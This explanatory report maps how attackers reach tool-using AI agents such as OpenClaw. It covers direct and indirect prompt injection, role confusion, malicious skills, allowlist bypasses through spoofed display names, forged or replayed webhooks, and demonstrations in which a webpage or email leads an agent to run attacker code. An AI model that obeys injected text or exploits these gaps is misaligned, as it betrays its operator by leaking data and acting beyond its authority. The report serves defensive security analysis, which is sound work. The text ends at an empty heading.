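# Who Attacks Tool-Using AI Agents, and Through Which Entry Points

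## How a tool-using agent receives messages, content, skills and device connections

A tool-using AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that its output can send messages, run commands, or read and change files. People use these agents to answer email, keep calendars, write code and fill in forms. To do this work, agents need to take in chat messages, webpages, documents, skills, and connections from phones and other computers. Skills are installable packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that tell an agent how to do a task. Each of these inputs is an entry point, an interface through which an attacker's text, code or connection can first reach the agent. Different people can use different entry points. For example, anyone with an email account can write to a mailbox, but normally only a skill's developer can put instructions into that skill.

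OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computer or a rented server, has the fullest public record of flaws. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. After a trademark dispute, it became Moltbot in January 2026 and then OpenClaw on 29 January, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026). It spread quickly, and *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had more than 330,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. In February 2026 Steinberger announced that he would join OpenAI and that he planned to hand the project to an independent foundation (Willison, 2026).

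OpenClaw's central component is the gateway, a server that authenticates connections, routes messages and passes commands between the other parts. Channels are the messaging services, such as Slack, Telegram or WhatsApp, through which the agent receives and sends messages. The agent runtime is the code that assembles text for the language model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The model usually runs at a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Skills come mostly from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, where developers publish them. Nodes are phones and computers whose functions the agent can use. They connect to the gateway over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that either side can send messages at any time.

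Little of this is unique to OpenClaw. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in similar terms, with a message, a context window and tools that run in a loop.

### An example deployment

An agent's operator is the person or team that runs it and whose instructions it should follow. Ruth, an invented operator, manages a small architecture practice and runs OpenClaw on a desktop computer in the office. The agent is in the practice's Slack workspace, where twelve employees use one channel for current projects and share a second with outside contractors. Only Ruth can send the agent direct messages, but it answers anyone who mentions it in either channel.

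The agent also handles the practice's Gmail mailbox, which receives email from clients, suppliers and strangers. Each new email starts a run in which the agent sorts the mail. Ruth has installed two skills from ClawHub. One consists of written instructions for turning notes into task lists; the other extracts figures from invoices and includes a script. Ruth's Android phone connects as a node over a private network and lets the agent read notifications, contacts and text messages. All other settings are OpenClaw's defaults.

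### One request, from Slack message to reply

Ruth sends the agent a direct message in Slack: summarise my Slack messages and make a to-do list. (Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, give a nearly identical request as a typical use.)

The message arrives at a channel adapter, the component that talks to Slack. The adapter checks the sender against an allowlist, the list of senders whose messages the agent will accept. By default, a stranger who sends the agent a direct message receives only a code until the operator approves the pairing, the step by which a new sender or device becomes trusted (OpenClaw, *Access control and allowlists*). In a shared channel, the default is that the operator must have listed the channel and the message must mention the agent (OpenClaw, *Slack access control*). So far, the only outside text involved is Ruth's.

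Next the adapter computes a session key, which identifies the stored conversation the message belongs to, and adds the message to the gateway's queue. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes the key as "a routing selector, not an authorization token", meaning that it determines where the message goes but grants no permission. By default, all direct messages go into one main session, regardless of app or sender. If Ruth later allowed a colleague to message the agent, the colleague's messages would be stored in the same conversation as hers.

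The runtime then builds the context window, which is all the text the model reads at one step. OpenClaw's *Context* lists what goes into it: a system prompt with rules, tools and available skills; files from the agent's workspace; the conversation so far; earlier tool results; and any attachments. In its sample measurement, the system prompt is about 9,600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the formal descriptions of the tools add another 8,000. Ruth's nine words are a very small part of what the model reads, and OpenClaw's developers wrote much of the rest.

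The developers of Ruth's two skills also wrote some of the text the model reads. OpenClaw puts each skill's name, description and file location into the system prompt, and the model opens the full instruction file, SKILL.md, only when a task seems to call for it. In an April 2026 analysis, however, Suwansathit and colleagues described the instruction files as loading at the start of a session. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads the body of a skill only when the skill is used. Loading the body later reduces the text that is always present to a short description, but either way the developer's text reaches the model without the developer sending the agent a message.

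The model then produces either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given settings. Here it asks to read recent Slack messages. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* specifies that the runtime checks the settings against the tool's expected format before running the tool. This check catches malformed requests but doesn't cover why the model made the request.

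The Slack messages, written by twelve employees and some contractors, enter the context window as a tool result. None of these people had to be on the allowlist for direct messages. OpenClaw has separate settings for who may trigger the agent and whose text reaches the model, and by default it includes quoted messages and thread history from everyone.

The loop repeats for as long as the model keeps calling tools. The model might open a link from the projects channel and read what the webpage's author wrote, or search the mailbox for a deadline and read a client's email. If it picks the task-list skill, it reads the developer's full instructions. The phone can also return a stranger's words, because OpenClaw's *Nodes* lists notifications and text messages among the data an Android device can return. When the model finally writes the to-do list, the gateway delivers it to Slack and OpenClaw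 saves the transcript, so text from this run can still be in the model's context when Ruth makes another request tomorrow.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Suppose one contractor's message tells the agent to email the project folder to an outside address. Ruth wants the model to summarise that instruction, not obey it. Prompt injection is text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker sends it to the agent and indirect if the attacker plants it in material the agent reads. The contractor could do either in the same Slack channel, by mentioning the agent in the message (direct) or by leaving the message for the agent to find while preparing a summary (indirect).

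In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that comparing the two attacks is misleading. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next, whether the sequence contains a recruiter's instruction to score a CV or a hidden instruction in the CV to approve the candidate.

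Developers label the parts of the sequence as system, user or tool text, and they train models to give weight to these labels. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes that measure which role a model internally assigns to a passage. They found that injected text occupies the same region of the model's representations as the trusted role it imitates. If a command in a webpage sounds like a user, the model represents it as user text even though it is labelled as a tool result. In one test, they inserted fabricated reasoning, written to resemble the model's own, into prompts and tool outputs. The attack succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models on tasks where the baseline was close to zero, and the degree of role confusion predicted success before the model had generated any tokens.

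This refines David C's account. Models evidently do infer something about who is speaking, but largely from style, which an attacker controls.

OpenClaw wraps fetched pages, emails and document text in its own boundary markers, which label them as untrusted. It also uses ordinary code to strip out the special tokens that some self-hosted models would read as the start of a new speaker's turn, which closes that specific route. The markers are only more text in the model's input, so their effect depends on how well the model handles them, which varies a good deal. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 agent scenarios, in which attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

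The contest's average success rate of 0.5% understates the risk because it counts only attacks in which the agent both did the harmful thing and concealed it from the user. A stranger can also write to Ruth's mailbox more than once. If attempts were independent, a hundred of them at 0.5% each would give about a 39% chance of at least one success. Attackers who adapt to a particular defence succeed far more often than the contest average, and OpenClaw cites published success rates above 80%. In the post that introduced the name OpenClaw, Steinberger called prompt injection "an industry-wide unsolved problem".

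The damage comes from what the agent is allowed to do, which includes opening Ruth's mailbox when the contractor cannot. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone induces it to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. No one has to steal a password, and the mailbox log would record only the agent using access Ruth gave it. In conventional software, the fix is to have the deputy check whom it is acting for. But a language model's tool call carries no reliable record of which sentence in the context window prompted it, so there is little to check. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that designers should limit what a confused model can do, because they cannot count on preventing the confusion.

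### Text to read and connections to authenticate

When a device connects and claims to be Ruth's phone, the gateway checks the claim with ordinary code, not a language model. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, every connecting device must present an identity and sign a fresh challenge, and a new device normally needs approval. Persuasive text can't make an invalid signature pass, so an impostor needs a flaw in the code, a careless configuration or a stolen credential. A programmer can completely fix a flaw in the code, which nobody can yet do for a model's susceptibility to injection.

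One attack can use both kinds of weakness. OSV's *CVE-2026-41358* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, describes a bug in versions of OpenClaw before 2026.4.2. When a person on the allowlist replied in a Slack thread, OpenClaw passed the thread's other messages to the model without checking whether their senders were on the allowlist. The missing check was a bug in ordinary code, and an update fixed it. The bug only let an attacker put text in front of the model, which might or might not act on it. The entry rates the flaw as low severity.

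Skills also straddle the division. Their instructions work on the model as text, while their scripts are programs that the agent can run.

OpenClaw closes reports of prompt injection unless the attacker also gets past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can access). Its published advisories therefore cover code failures much more fully than failures of the model's judgement.

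### The five trust boundaries

OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a community-maintained draft, divides the system at five trust boundaries. At each one, material from a less trusted source reaches a more trusted part of the system.

| Boundary | Main controls | What meets it in Ruth's deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Channel access | Pairing, allowlists, gateway passwords and tokens | Slack messages to the agent; the phone's connection |
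| Session isolation | Session keys, tool policies for each agent, transcripts | Ruth's direct messages, the two channels, the runs that emails start |
| Tool execution | Sandbox or command approvals, blocks on requests to internal network addresses | Slack reads, commands on the office computer, requests to the phone |
| External content | Markers and a security notice around fetched text | Webpages and emails |
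| Supply chain | Scans of published skills, a 14-day minimum age for publishers' GitHub accounts | The two skills from ClawHub |

The threat model draws the boundaries as a stack, but an attacker does not have to cross them from top to bottom. A skill enters at the supply chain boundary and a webpage at the external content boundary, so neither has to pass the sender checks at the top.

Some of the boundaries are also weaker in a default installation than the diagram suggests. The threat model lists a sandbox built with Docker, a tool for isolating programs, as the default for tool execution. However, OpenClaw's advice on prompt injection describes sandboxing as opt-in, and its trust model allows commands on the host computer without approval prompts. On Ruth's settings, a command that the model requests runs directly on the office desktop. The diagram also shows a separate session key for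 each sender, but the default puts all direct messages into one session. In the supply chain, according to the threat model, nothing isolates an installed skill from the agent's privileges, and a sandbox for skills is among the changes it recommends most urgently. Ruth's contractors' channel is a further problem because each OpenClaw gateway supports only a single operator or a team whose members trust one another.

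## What each attacker controls, and where flaws have been reported

Ruth's agent could face several kinds of attacker. In their May 2026 analysis, Jin and colleagues sort attackers by the layer of OpenClaw they reach first. At the channel layer, an outsider sends the agent messages, or a participant in a public channel posts text that contains hidden instructions. At the content layer, the attacker controls a webpage, document or email that the agent retrieves. Developers of malicious skills distribute them through ClawHub. A device impersonator connects to the gateway over the WebSocket as if it were a legitimate node. In shared deployments, another user of the same agent can influence what it does for everyone else.

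A content author has to control something the agent is likely to read. An email address is enough to reach Ruth's mailbox, but the author of a webpage has to get the agent to open that page. A skill developer has to get the skill installed or activated. Someone who wants to contaminate another user's session needs shared state, weak isolation between sessions, or later access to a conversation that the malicious input has already shaped. In OpenClaw, a message sender must be on the allowlist and an impostor device needs an approved device identity, unless they can bypass these checks.

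Jin and colleagues group attackers' objectives into three categories. Goal hijacking redirects the agent from the user's task to operations the attacker chooses. Data exfiltration extracts conversation history, local files, credentials or other sensitive information. Destructive execution triggers harmful actions such as deleting files, sending unauthorised messages or running malicious code. The categories overlap a good deal. If a contractor's hidden instruction leads the agent to email the project folder to a stranger, the contractor has hijacked the task, taken data and sent an unauthorised message. Data exfiltration and destructive execution become more serious once the operator connects sensitive accounts or powerful tools.

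The table applies the classification to an OpenClaw deployment like Ruth's.

| Attacker | What they control | Access they need | What the victim must do | When the attack takes effect | Trust assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message sender | Direct messages and attachments | An account on the channel, and a place on the allowlist or a way past it | Approve the sender, unless the sender gets past the check | When the agent processes the message | An accepted sender is who they appear to be and means no harm |
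| Public-channel participant | Posts and thread replies | Membership of a channel the agent reads | Ask the agent about the channel; nothing if the participant can mention the agent | At the mention, or when the agent next reads the posts | Channel members supply information, not orders |
| Other user of a shared agent | Their own requests, and whatever these leave in shared sessions or memory | Ordinary permission to use the agent | Keep using the agent | At once or in a later session | Everyone who shares the gateway trusts everyone else |
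| Content author | A webpage, document or email | A place where the agent will look | Give the agent a task that leads there; nothing if incoming email starts a run | When the agent reads the content | The model will treat retrieved text as data |
| Skill developer | Instructions and scripts | An account on the registry | Install the skill | When the skill loads or its script runs, possibly many times | An installed skill does what the operator intended |
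| Device impersonator | A connection and its claims about identity | A network path to the gateway, plus a flaw or a stolen credential | Often nothing; sometimes approve a pairing request | Once the gateway accepts the connection | A device that passes the check belongs to the operator |

### Insiders, network attackers and compromised services

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) instead describe five classes of adversary for tool-using agents in general. Three broadly match attackers in the table: an outsider with no special access, a provider of malicious content, and a supply-chain attacker. The supply-chain class is wider than Jin and colleagues' skill developer because it also includes someone who poisons a model or database before the agent's developers build it into their system.

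The other two classes are new. An insider has direct access to the agent's configuration, prompts or secrets and could plant instructions in the system prompt or switch off logging to prepare a later attack. A compromised service is one the agent relies on that an attacker has taken over. An attacker who took over the practice's Gmail account, for example, could place instructions in what looked like ordinary correspondence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's reference agent has no paired phones or computers, and their list does not include a device impersonator.

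Dehghantanha and Homayoun also distinguish seven objectives, compared with Jin and colleagues' three. Those three don't clearly cover an attacker who runs up the operator's bills by making the agent loop, or one who wants only a lasting foothold. Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify a foothold as an "enabler", a step that gives the attacker more leverage, and they classify stolen data, fraud and wasted money as outcomes.

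Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, review research on how an agent gets permission to act. They describe positions that an adversary can occupy, which include a content author, an insider who grants credentials that are too broad, and a tool provider who misrepresents a tool in its name or description. They also add three positions that the other two lists lack:

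- A network attacker intercepts calls between components or replays old ones.
- A compromised sub-agent, to which the main agent has delegated part of a task, induces the main agent to do something outside that task.
- A user gives instructions beyond their own authority, perhaps through carelessness.

A sub-agent differs from the other attackers because someone has to compromise it first, so it is more a stage in an attack than a starting point. It is also useful to include careless users, because a well-meaning employee who pastes a malicious document into a chat can cause the same damage as the document's author.

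OpenClaw is not designed to stop insiders. Its *Security Policy* treats anyone who can modify the agent's configuration files as a trusted operator. If one of Ruth's employees can log in to the office desktop and edit those files, OpenClaw gives that employee Ruth's authority. Jin and colleagues' list is still the most practical starting point for this system because each attacker on it faces a different control, but it leaves out insiders, who are already past those controls.

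### One person, several entry points

One attacker can have several ways in. Suppose one of Ruth's contractors is angry about an unpaid invoice. The contractor can mention the agent in Slack, write to the practice's mailbox, put text in a document that the agent will later summarise, or publish a skill and hope that Ruth installs it. Removing the contractor from Slack closes only the first of these. The mailbox is also open to clients, suppliers, strangers and anyone who has broken into one of their accounts.

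The attacker's technique is also separate from the entry point. The contractor could use the same injected sentence in the Slack message, the email, the document and the skill. Attackers can also use unrelated techniques at a single entry point. In some channels, for example, a flaw in OpenClaw's code once let an attacker get past the allowlist by changing their display name to match a permitted one. Getting the model to follow the attacker's message after that is a different technique, prompt injection.

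Kinds of prompt injection are often named for the route the instructions take. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents that uses OpenClaw as its case study, adds "guidance injection" to direct and indirect injection. The term covers instructions in skill descriptions or in the output of tool servers. According to the paper, guidance injection differs from the other two because the agent treats the tool layer as authoritative. The model can therefore give the same instruction more or less weight depending on its route.

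### What 470 advisories record

Researchers usually count flaws by the part of the system that contains them, so the counts don't directly show which attackers could use those flaws. The largest count for OpenClaw comes from Suwansathit and colleagues, who classified 470 security advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. A security advisory is a notice that describes a flaw and, usually, which versions have it and how to fix it. The study compares the full set with an earlier set from February.

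| Part of OpenClaw | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway WebSocket | 40 | 121 |
| Channel input | 35 | 119 |
| Command filter (exec policy engine) | 46 | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | 40 | 69 |
| Container boundary (the Docker sandbox) | 17 | 39 |
| Plugin and skill distribution | 7 | 28 |
| Agent context window | 5 | 11 |
| Host system, model provider and links between agents | 0 | 6 |
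| Total | 190 | 470 |

The gateway and the channels together account for just over half of the advisories. The gateway also has the most severe ones, with 7 rated critical and 47 high. Most attackers reach the command filter, tool dispatch and the container only after getting in somewhere else, so those 185 advisories are weak evidence of who attacks. A gateway advisory also need not involve an impostor device, since Suwansathit and colleagues describe one chain that begins with a tool call from the agent itself and ends with control of the computer.

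The advisory counts don't show that the gateway is eleven times as dangerous as the context window, partly because they depend on how much code there is and how often its developers repeat a mistake. OpenClaw has 15 channel adapters, each with its own code for checking senders. A single shared function could have prevented the flaws in 13 of the 35 channel advisories in the February set, which all recorded the error of accepting a name as proof of identity even though users can change it.

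The counts also depend on where researchers have looked. The command filter had the most reported flaws in February but was third by April, behind the gateway and the channels. Its total still rose from 46 to 77, so its lower rank does not necessarily mean it had become safer.

Advisories describe faults in OpenClaw's code, but some of the most effective attacks don't need such a fault. The 11 context-window advisories include cases where OpenClaw copied Slack channel metadata into the system prompt or inserted log headers without treating them as untrusted. They don't measure how often someone has fooled the model. The advisories also leave out most malicious skills. Jin and colleagues report that 335 have appeared on ClawHub, so the 28 advisories about plugin and skill distribution could cover at most a small fraction of them.

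*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026) finds a different balance in reports from Reddit and GitHub, which it maps to standard categories of software weakness. Access problems, such as exposed gateways and agents that exceed their permissions, make up 35.3% of the weaknesses, and injection of all kinds makes up 16.7%. Prompt injection and similar risks feature more in the Reddit reports, while the GitHub issues more often concern faulty input validation. This difference is to be expected, since developers use GitHub to get code changed.

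OpenClaw's own threat model rates 13 threats for likelihood and impact, based on judgement rather than the number of reports. Direct prompt injection and malicious skills both have a high likelihood and a critical impact, which makes them top priority (P0). The only other P0 threat is credential theft through a skill, with a medium likelihood and a critical impact. Indirect prompt injection is P1, with a high likelihood and a high impact. Spoofing a permitted sender is P2 because OpenClaw considers it unlikely, even though channel input has 119 advisories.

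These ratings come from a community draft and are not measurements. The matrix rates the impact of direct injection higher than that of indirect injection without explaining why. For Ruth, the order could well be reversed, because strangers can't send her agent a direct message under the default settings, but any of them can email it. Still, the matrix covers attacks that the advisories leave out, and it is probably the better guide to malicious skills. OpenClaw's trust model describes ordinary failures similarly, and most of them amount to ["someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked"].

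### Why prompt injection alone does not count as a vulnerability

The gap between the advisories and the risk matrix exists partly because OpenClaw requires a report of prompt injection to also show a way past another boundary. The maintainers justify this rule in the security policy by saying that the model is "not a trusted principal", meaning that no security guarantee should depend on its good judgement. They already assume that injected text can manipulate the model, so protection has to come from authentication, tool policies, sandboxing, command approvals and control of the host computer. They want reports of failures in those protections. A report showing only that the model obeyed a malicious email gives them no new information and no faulty code to repair.

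Some prompt injection attacks do qualify. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) and GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) describe weaknesses in a guard that should have stopped the model from changing protected settings. The guard was an explicit boundary between the model and the operator. The first advisory is rated high and the second medium.

The policy excludes much more than prompt injection. Plugins count as trusted code once the operator has installed them, and the maintainers do not accept reports that depend on hostile users sharing a gateway or on exposing the gateway to the public internet. These rules exclude most of the attacks in Jin and colleagues' list by content authors, skill developers and other users of a shared agent. But someone who defeats the sender check or the device check clearly crosses a boundary. Those checks belong to the channels and the gateway, which have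 the most advisories.

Other companies have similar rules. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes an attack that exploits model hallucinations to bring attacker-controlled material into an agent. OpenClaw closed a report of the attack because it depended on "a trusted operator installing attacker-controlled skill content". Cursor, which makes a coding tool, replied that its bounty programme excludes prompt injections that ask the AI to run untrusted instructions. OpenAI replied that the content of prompts and responses is out of scope unless it has a further, verifiable effect on security. The developers of Cline, another coding agent, said they would consider warnings or guardrails. OpenClaw's reasoning is weakest when the agent picks the skill itself, because the operator may never have looked at it.

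Surapani and colleagues object to how such policies divide the problem. They classify prompt injection as an authorisation bypass, a form of the confused deputy problem. If a contractor gets the contents of Ruth's mailbox by leaving an instruction in Slack, access control has failed, regardless of why the model followed the instruction. *ASTELD* likewise treats injection in agents as an authorisation problem, not a content moderation problem.

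Suwansathit and colleagues explain that the usual controls may not detect a manipulated model, because it can request a tool that the policy allows. OpenClaw's rule excludes reports of attacks that rely entirely on permitted calls, because such attacks bypass no boundary.

A narrower criticism concerns OpenClaw's default settings. In *BrokenClaw Part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet (2026) showed how an email could lead OpenClaw to run an attacker's code. The researcher accepts that the software behaved as documented and that prompt injection is out of scope, but argues that OpenClaw is "not secure by default" because operators have to turn on the sandbox themselves. MITRE (2026), which maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer in which a webpage caused the model to call an unrestricted execution tool.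 OpenClaw's maintainers would have had a valid report if the command had escaped from an enabled sandbox, but there was no sandbox or approval step to bypass. As a result, fewer successful attacks count as vulnerabilities when an installation has less protection.

OpenClaw's public statements on this are not entirely consistent. On its security programme page, OpenClaw promises that "Nothing is out of scope" and expressly includes skills from ClawHub. That promise is compatible with the reporting policy only if it describes what the maintainers will review themselves, not which outside reports they will accept. The same page lists command approval as a default, which the trust model contradicts. OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)*, which catalogues injection threats, lists the exclusion from vulnerability reports among the current mitigations for direct injection, although declining a report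 does not protect anyone.

The maintainers and their critics agree that the model is open to manipulation and that ordinary code should enforce limits. The maintainers' rule is reasonable for sorting reports, because a developer can patch a faulty guard but cannot patch a model's judgement in the same way. The rule is harder to defend when the guard is missing by default, because the maintainers chose that default and could change it.

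## People who message the agent directly, and how they get past sender checks

The simplest way to attack an agent is to send it a message. OpenClaw's main protection is ordinary code that checks who sent the message before the model reads it. OpenClaw gives each direct-message channel one of four policies.

| Policy | What happens to a stranger's direct message |
|---|---|
| Pairing (the default) | The stranger receives a code, and the gateway holds off until the operator approves the sender |
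| Allowlist | The gateway blocks the message and offers no code |
| Open | The agent processes the message, provided the operator has put the wildcard "*" in the allowlist |
| Disabled | The gateway ignores all direct messages |

A few channels don't follow the default. One example in OpenClaw's *Security* is ClickClack, a workspace channel where the gateway trusts every workspace member unless the operator changes the setting.

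A pairing code has eight characters and expires after an hour, according to OpenClaw's *Pairing*. The operator approves the code from the command line or in the gateway's control page, and the gateway then adds the sender's account to its list of approved senders. Approval covers direct messages but not groups.

An attacker would do better to persuade the operator than to guess a code, because the code only identifies a request and the operator still has to approve it. Someone could message Ruth's agent from a new account, then call her, claim to be an employee with a new phone and read out the code. If she approves the request without checking the account, the gateway will accept that account from then on. OpenClaw's *Initial access (AML.TA0004)* lists social engineering among the attacks on pairing, rates the remaining risk as medium, and recommends a shorter window and a confirmation step.

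The first approval on a new installation deserves the most care. If the gateway has no command owner yet, approving a sender from the command line also makes that sender the owner, who can change the configuration, restart the gateway and approve commands. On the control page, making the sender the owner is a separate choice. Later approvals only allow the sender to message the agent directly.

OpenClaw also caps the queue at three pending requests per channel account and ignores further ones until a place opens. The cap stops a stranger from flooding the operator with requests, though someone with three accounts could fill the queue and keep a real newcomer waiting.

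### From the platform's event to an accepted message

OpenClaw's *Nextcloud Talk* describes the whole sender check for one channel. Nextcloud Talk is the chat service in Nextcloud, a collaboration suite that organisations host themselves. It notifies the gateway of a new message through a webhook, an HTTP request that one server sends to another when something happens.

1. The Nextcloud server signs the request, using a secret it shares with the gateway, and sends it.
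2. The gateway checks the signature. It rejects the request if the signature is wrong; otherwise it stores the event and confirms receipt.
3. The gateway works out whether the message came from a direct conversation or a room. The event doesn't contain this information, so the gateway asks the Nextcloud server. If the operator hasn't supplied credentials for that lookup, the gateway treats every conversation as a room.
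4. The gateway compares the sender's ID with the allowlist and the approved senders. In a room, it also checks that the operator has allowed the room and, by default, that the message mentions the agent.
5. If the message passes, the gateway routes it to the agent's session. If it fails, the model never runs, although an unknown sender in a direct conversation may get a pairing code.

The signature shows that the event came from the platform, and the allowlist check then relies on what the platform reports about the sender. Researchers have found ways past both checks. Of the 35 channel advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues examined closely, 13 describe allowlist bypasses and 10 describe failures to authenticate webhooks. The other 12 concern adapters that leaked credentials or passed injected content to the agent. One adapter wrote Telegram bot tokens to debugging logs. The 35 come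 from the February snapshot, and the proportions may not hold for the 84 that researchers added by April, which brought the total to 119.

### Names that a stranger can take

All 13 allowlist bypasses came from trusting a name that users can change. Messaging platforms usually give each account an identifier the user can't change and let the user choose a display name.

In Nextcloud Talk, the actor.id field holds a sender's fixed identifier and actor.name holds their display name. The old code checked the sender's ID against the allowlist and, if it did not match, checked the display name. If an operator put "alice" on the allowlist, meaning the user whose ID is alice, a stranger on the same server with the ID mallory could change their display name to "alice". This needed no special privilege, and the agent would then treat the stranger as an approved sender.

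OSV's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing* (2026) rates this flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. It affected both direct messages and rooms, but only for operators who had installed the optional Nextcloud Talk plugin. Version 2026.2.6 fixed it.

Exploiting Telegram's version of the flaw takes more luck. Every Telegram account has a permanent number, and its user may also register a username such as @alice. A stranger can't take @alice while its owner holds it, but if she gives it up, whoever registers it next would inherit her place on the allowlist. The operator would see no change, since the entry would still read @alice. OSV's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity.

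In both flaws, the code did what its developers intended. Before the fix, OpenClaw's Telegram documentation said that the allowlist accepted "numeric IDs and usernames". People know their friends' usernames but rarely their numeric IDs, which the documentation suggested finding by messaging the bot and reading its log. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw's automated tests confirmed that matching by name worked. In the Telegram fix, the developers kept one of these tests but reversed the expected result, so that OpenClaw now had to reject a message from a sender listed only by username.

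The developers fixed both flaws mainly by deleting code. The existing comparison with the fixed ID was sound, but a second comparison gave anyone who failed the first another chance to pass. In the Nextcloud Talk adapter, the developers removed the display name from the function's inputs. They also removed "name" from the kinds of match the function could report, so any other code that still relied on a name match would fail to compile.

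Deletion alone would have locked out Telegram users whom operators had listed by username. The developers therefore added a repair command that asks Telegram which account holds each listed username and replaces the username with that account's number. But if someone else had already taken over @alice, the command would write the new owner's number into the allowlist and make the mistake permanent. Operators who run it would be wise to confirm each number with the intended person.

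### How the error came back

The February fixes did not remove name matching everywhere. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25425* records a Discord fix in version 2026.2.22 that made the gateway prefer user IDs where it could find them but kept name entries working "for compatibility". A further code change, *make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in*, made Discord display-name matching available only through a setting whose name begins with "dangerously".

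The error then turned up at an earlier step in the adapters for Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams, according to an analysis reported in VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access*. An adapter might correctly compare fixed IDs when a message arrived, but at startup it converted any names on the allowlist into IDs by looking them up on the platform. An attacker who had taken a listed name before the restart could get their own ID onto the list, and every later check would accept them.

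Ruth's agent uses Slack, so this could have affected her. If she had listed herself as "Ruth" instead of by her Slack user ID, a contractor could have changed their display name to "Ruth" and waited for the office computer to reboot. OSV's *Slack allowFrom could bind to mutable display names* (2026) rates the Slack flaw 8.6 (high) and lists 2026.5.3 as the first stable version with the fix. OSV's *Privilege Escalation via Mutable Discord Display Names in allowFrom* (2026) gives the Discord flaw the same score. GitLab's *Matrix allowFrom could bind to mutable display names* (2026) and OSV's *Zalo allowFrom could bind to mutable display names* cover two more of the five channels.

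According to VPNCentral, a static analysis tool called agentgg found the five flaws. It turns old advisories into patterns and searches the rest of the code for matches. Only the allowlist pattern matched anything, and it matched in all five adapters. That is fairly good evidence that the maintainers had been fixing adapters one at a time instead of checking the others for the same mistake.

### Forged webhooks

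The allowlist check is only as reliable as the event it is based on. Nextcloud signs its webhooks with HMAC-SHA256, which means it hashes each message with a shared secret and attaches the result. The gateway repeats the calculation with its own copy of the secret and compares the two results. Someone without the secret can't produce a matching result, and changing even one character of the message makes the check fail. A valid signature therefore shows that a holder of the secret signed this exact message, but not who typed it, so the gateway relies on the platform to identify the sender.

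If the gateway skips the signature check, anyone who can reach its webhook address can forge the whole event, including the sender's ID. An allowlist of fixed account numbers then gives little protection, because the forger can use a listed number.

Suwansathit and colleagues found that adapters often skipped the check because of exceptions for local or proxied traffic. The optional voice-call plugin, which receives events from the telephone service Twilio, had one such exception. Developers who test on their own computer often use a tunnel such as ngrok, which gives the computer a temporary public address and forwards incoming requests to it. Checking a Twilio signature requires the public address, but the plugin sees only the local one, so OpenClaw offered a compatibility option that accepted local requests without a valid signature. Because the tunnel program runs on the same computer,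 every request it forwards appears to be local, so the option also accepted requests that came from outside.

OSV's *OpenClaw Twilio voice-call webhook auth bypass when ngrok loopback compatibility is enabled* (2026) describes an option that made the voice-call plugin accept outsiders' requests as if they came from Twilio. The option's documentation called it "less secure", which Suwansathit and colleagues consider too mild. OSV rates the flaw as medium. The plugin and the option were both off by default, and an attacker also had to find the webhook's public address. After the fix, the plugin always checks the request's signature, and the option only lets it read the original address from headers that the ngrok tunnel adds.

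However, attackers can forge headers. A proxy, which is a server that passes requests on to another, commonly adds headers recording the address the client originally asked for. Corgea's *OpenClaw optional voice-call plugin* describes installations that accepted these headers during verification even when no trusted proxy had written them, so a client could supply its own and influence the result. Since version 2026.2.3, the plugin has ignored such headers unless the operator names the proxy as trusted.

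Missing configuration had a similar effect with Telnyx, another telephone service. Telnyx signs its requests with a private key, and the receiver checks the signature with the matching public key. OSV's *OpenClaw has Missing Webhook Authentication in Telnyx Provider Allowing Unauthenticated Requests* (2026) explains that if the operator hadn't entered the public key, the plugin accepted unsigned requests, which engineers call failing open. Rejecting every request until the key is entered is safer, and the operator will notice the problem at once because no calls get through. According to GCVE (2026), the fix included moving verification into a central helper and strengthening its tests.

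A signed request still passes the signature check when someone sends it again. To catch such replays, OpenClaw's Twilio code tracked an identifier for each request, but it read the identifier from a header that the signature did not cover. An attacker with a captured signed request could therefore change that header and resend the request as if it were new, according to GitLab's *OpenClaw's voice-call Twilio replay dedupe now bound to authenticated webhook identity* (2026).

 

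People can also reach another agent, ZeroClaw, through Nextcloud Talk. Its documentation tells operators to list senders by actor ID, which avoids the display-name flaw. But according to the same documentation, the gateway verifies signatures "when a secret is configured". An operator who doesn't configure one would apparently have no proof that an event came from Nextcloud, even with the right IDs listed, much as in the Telnyx case.

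### One check for fifteen platforms

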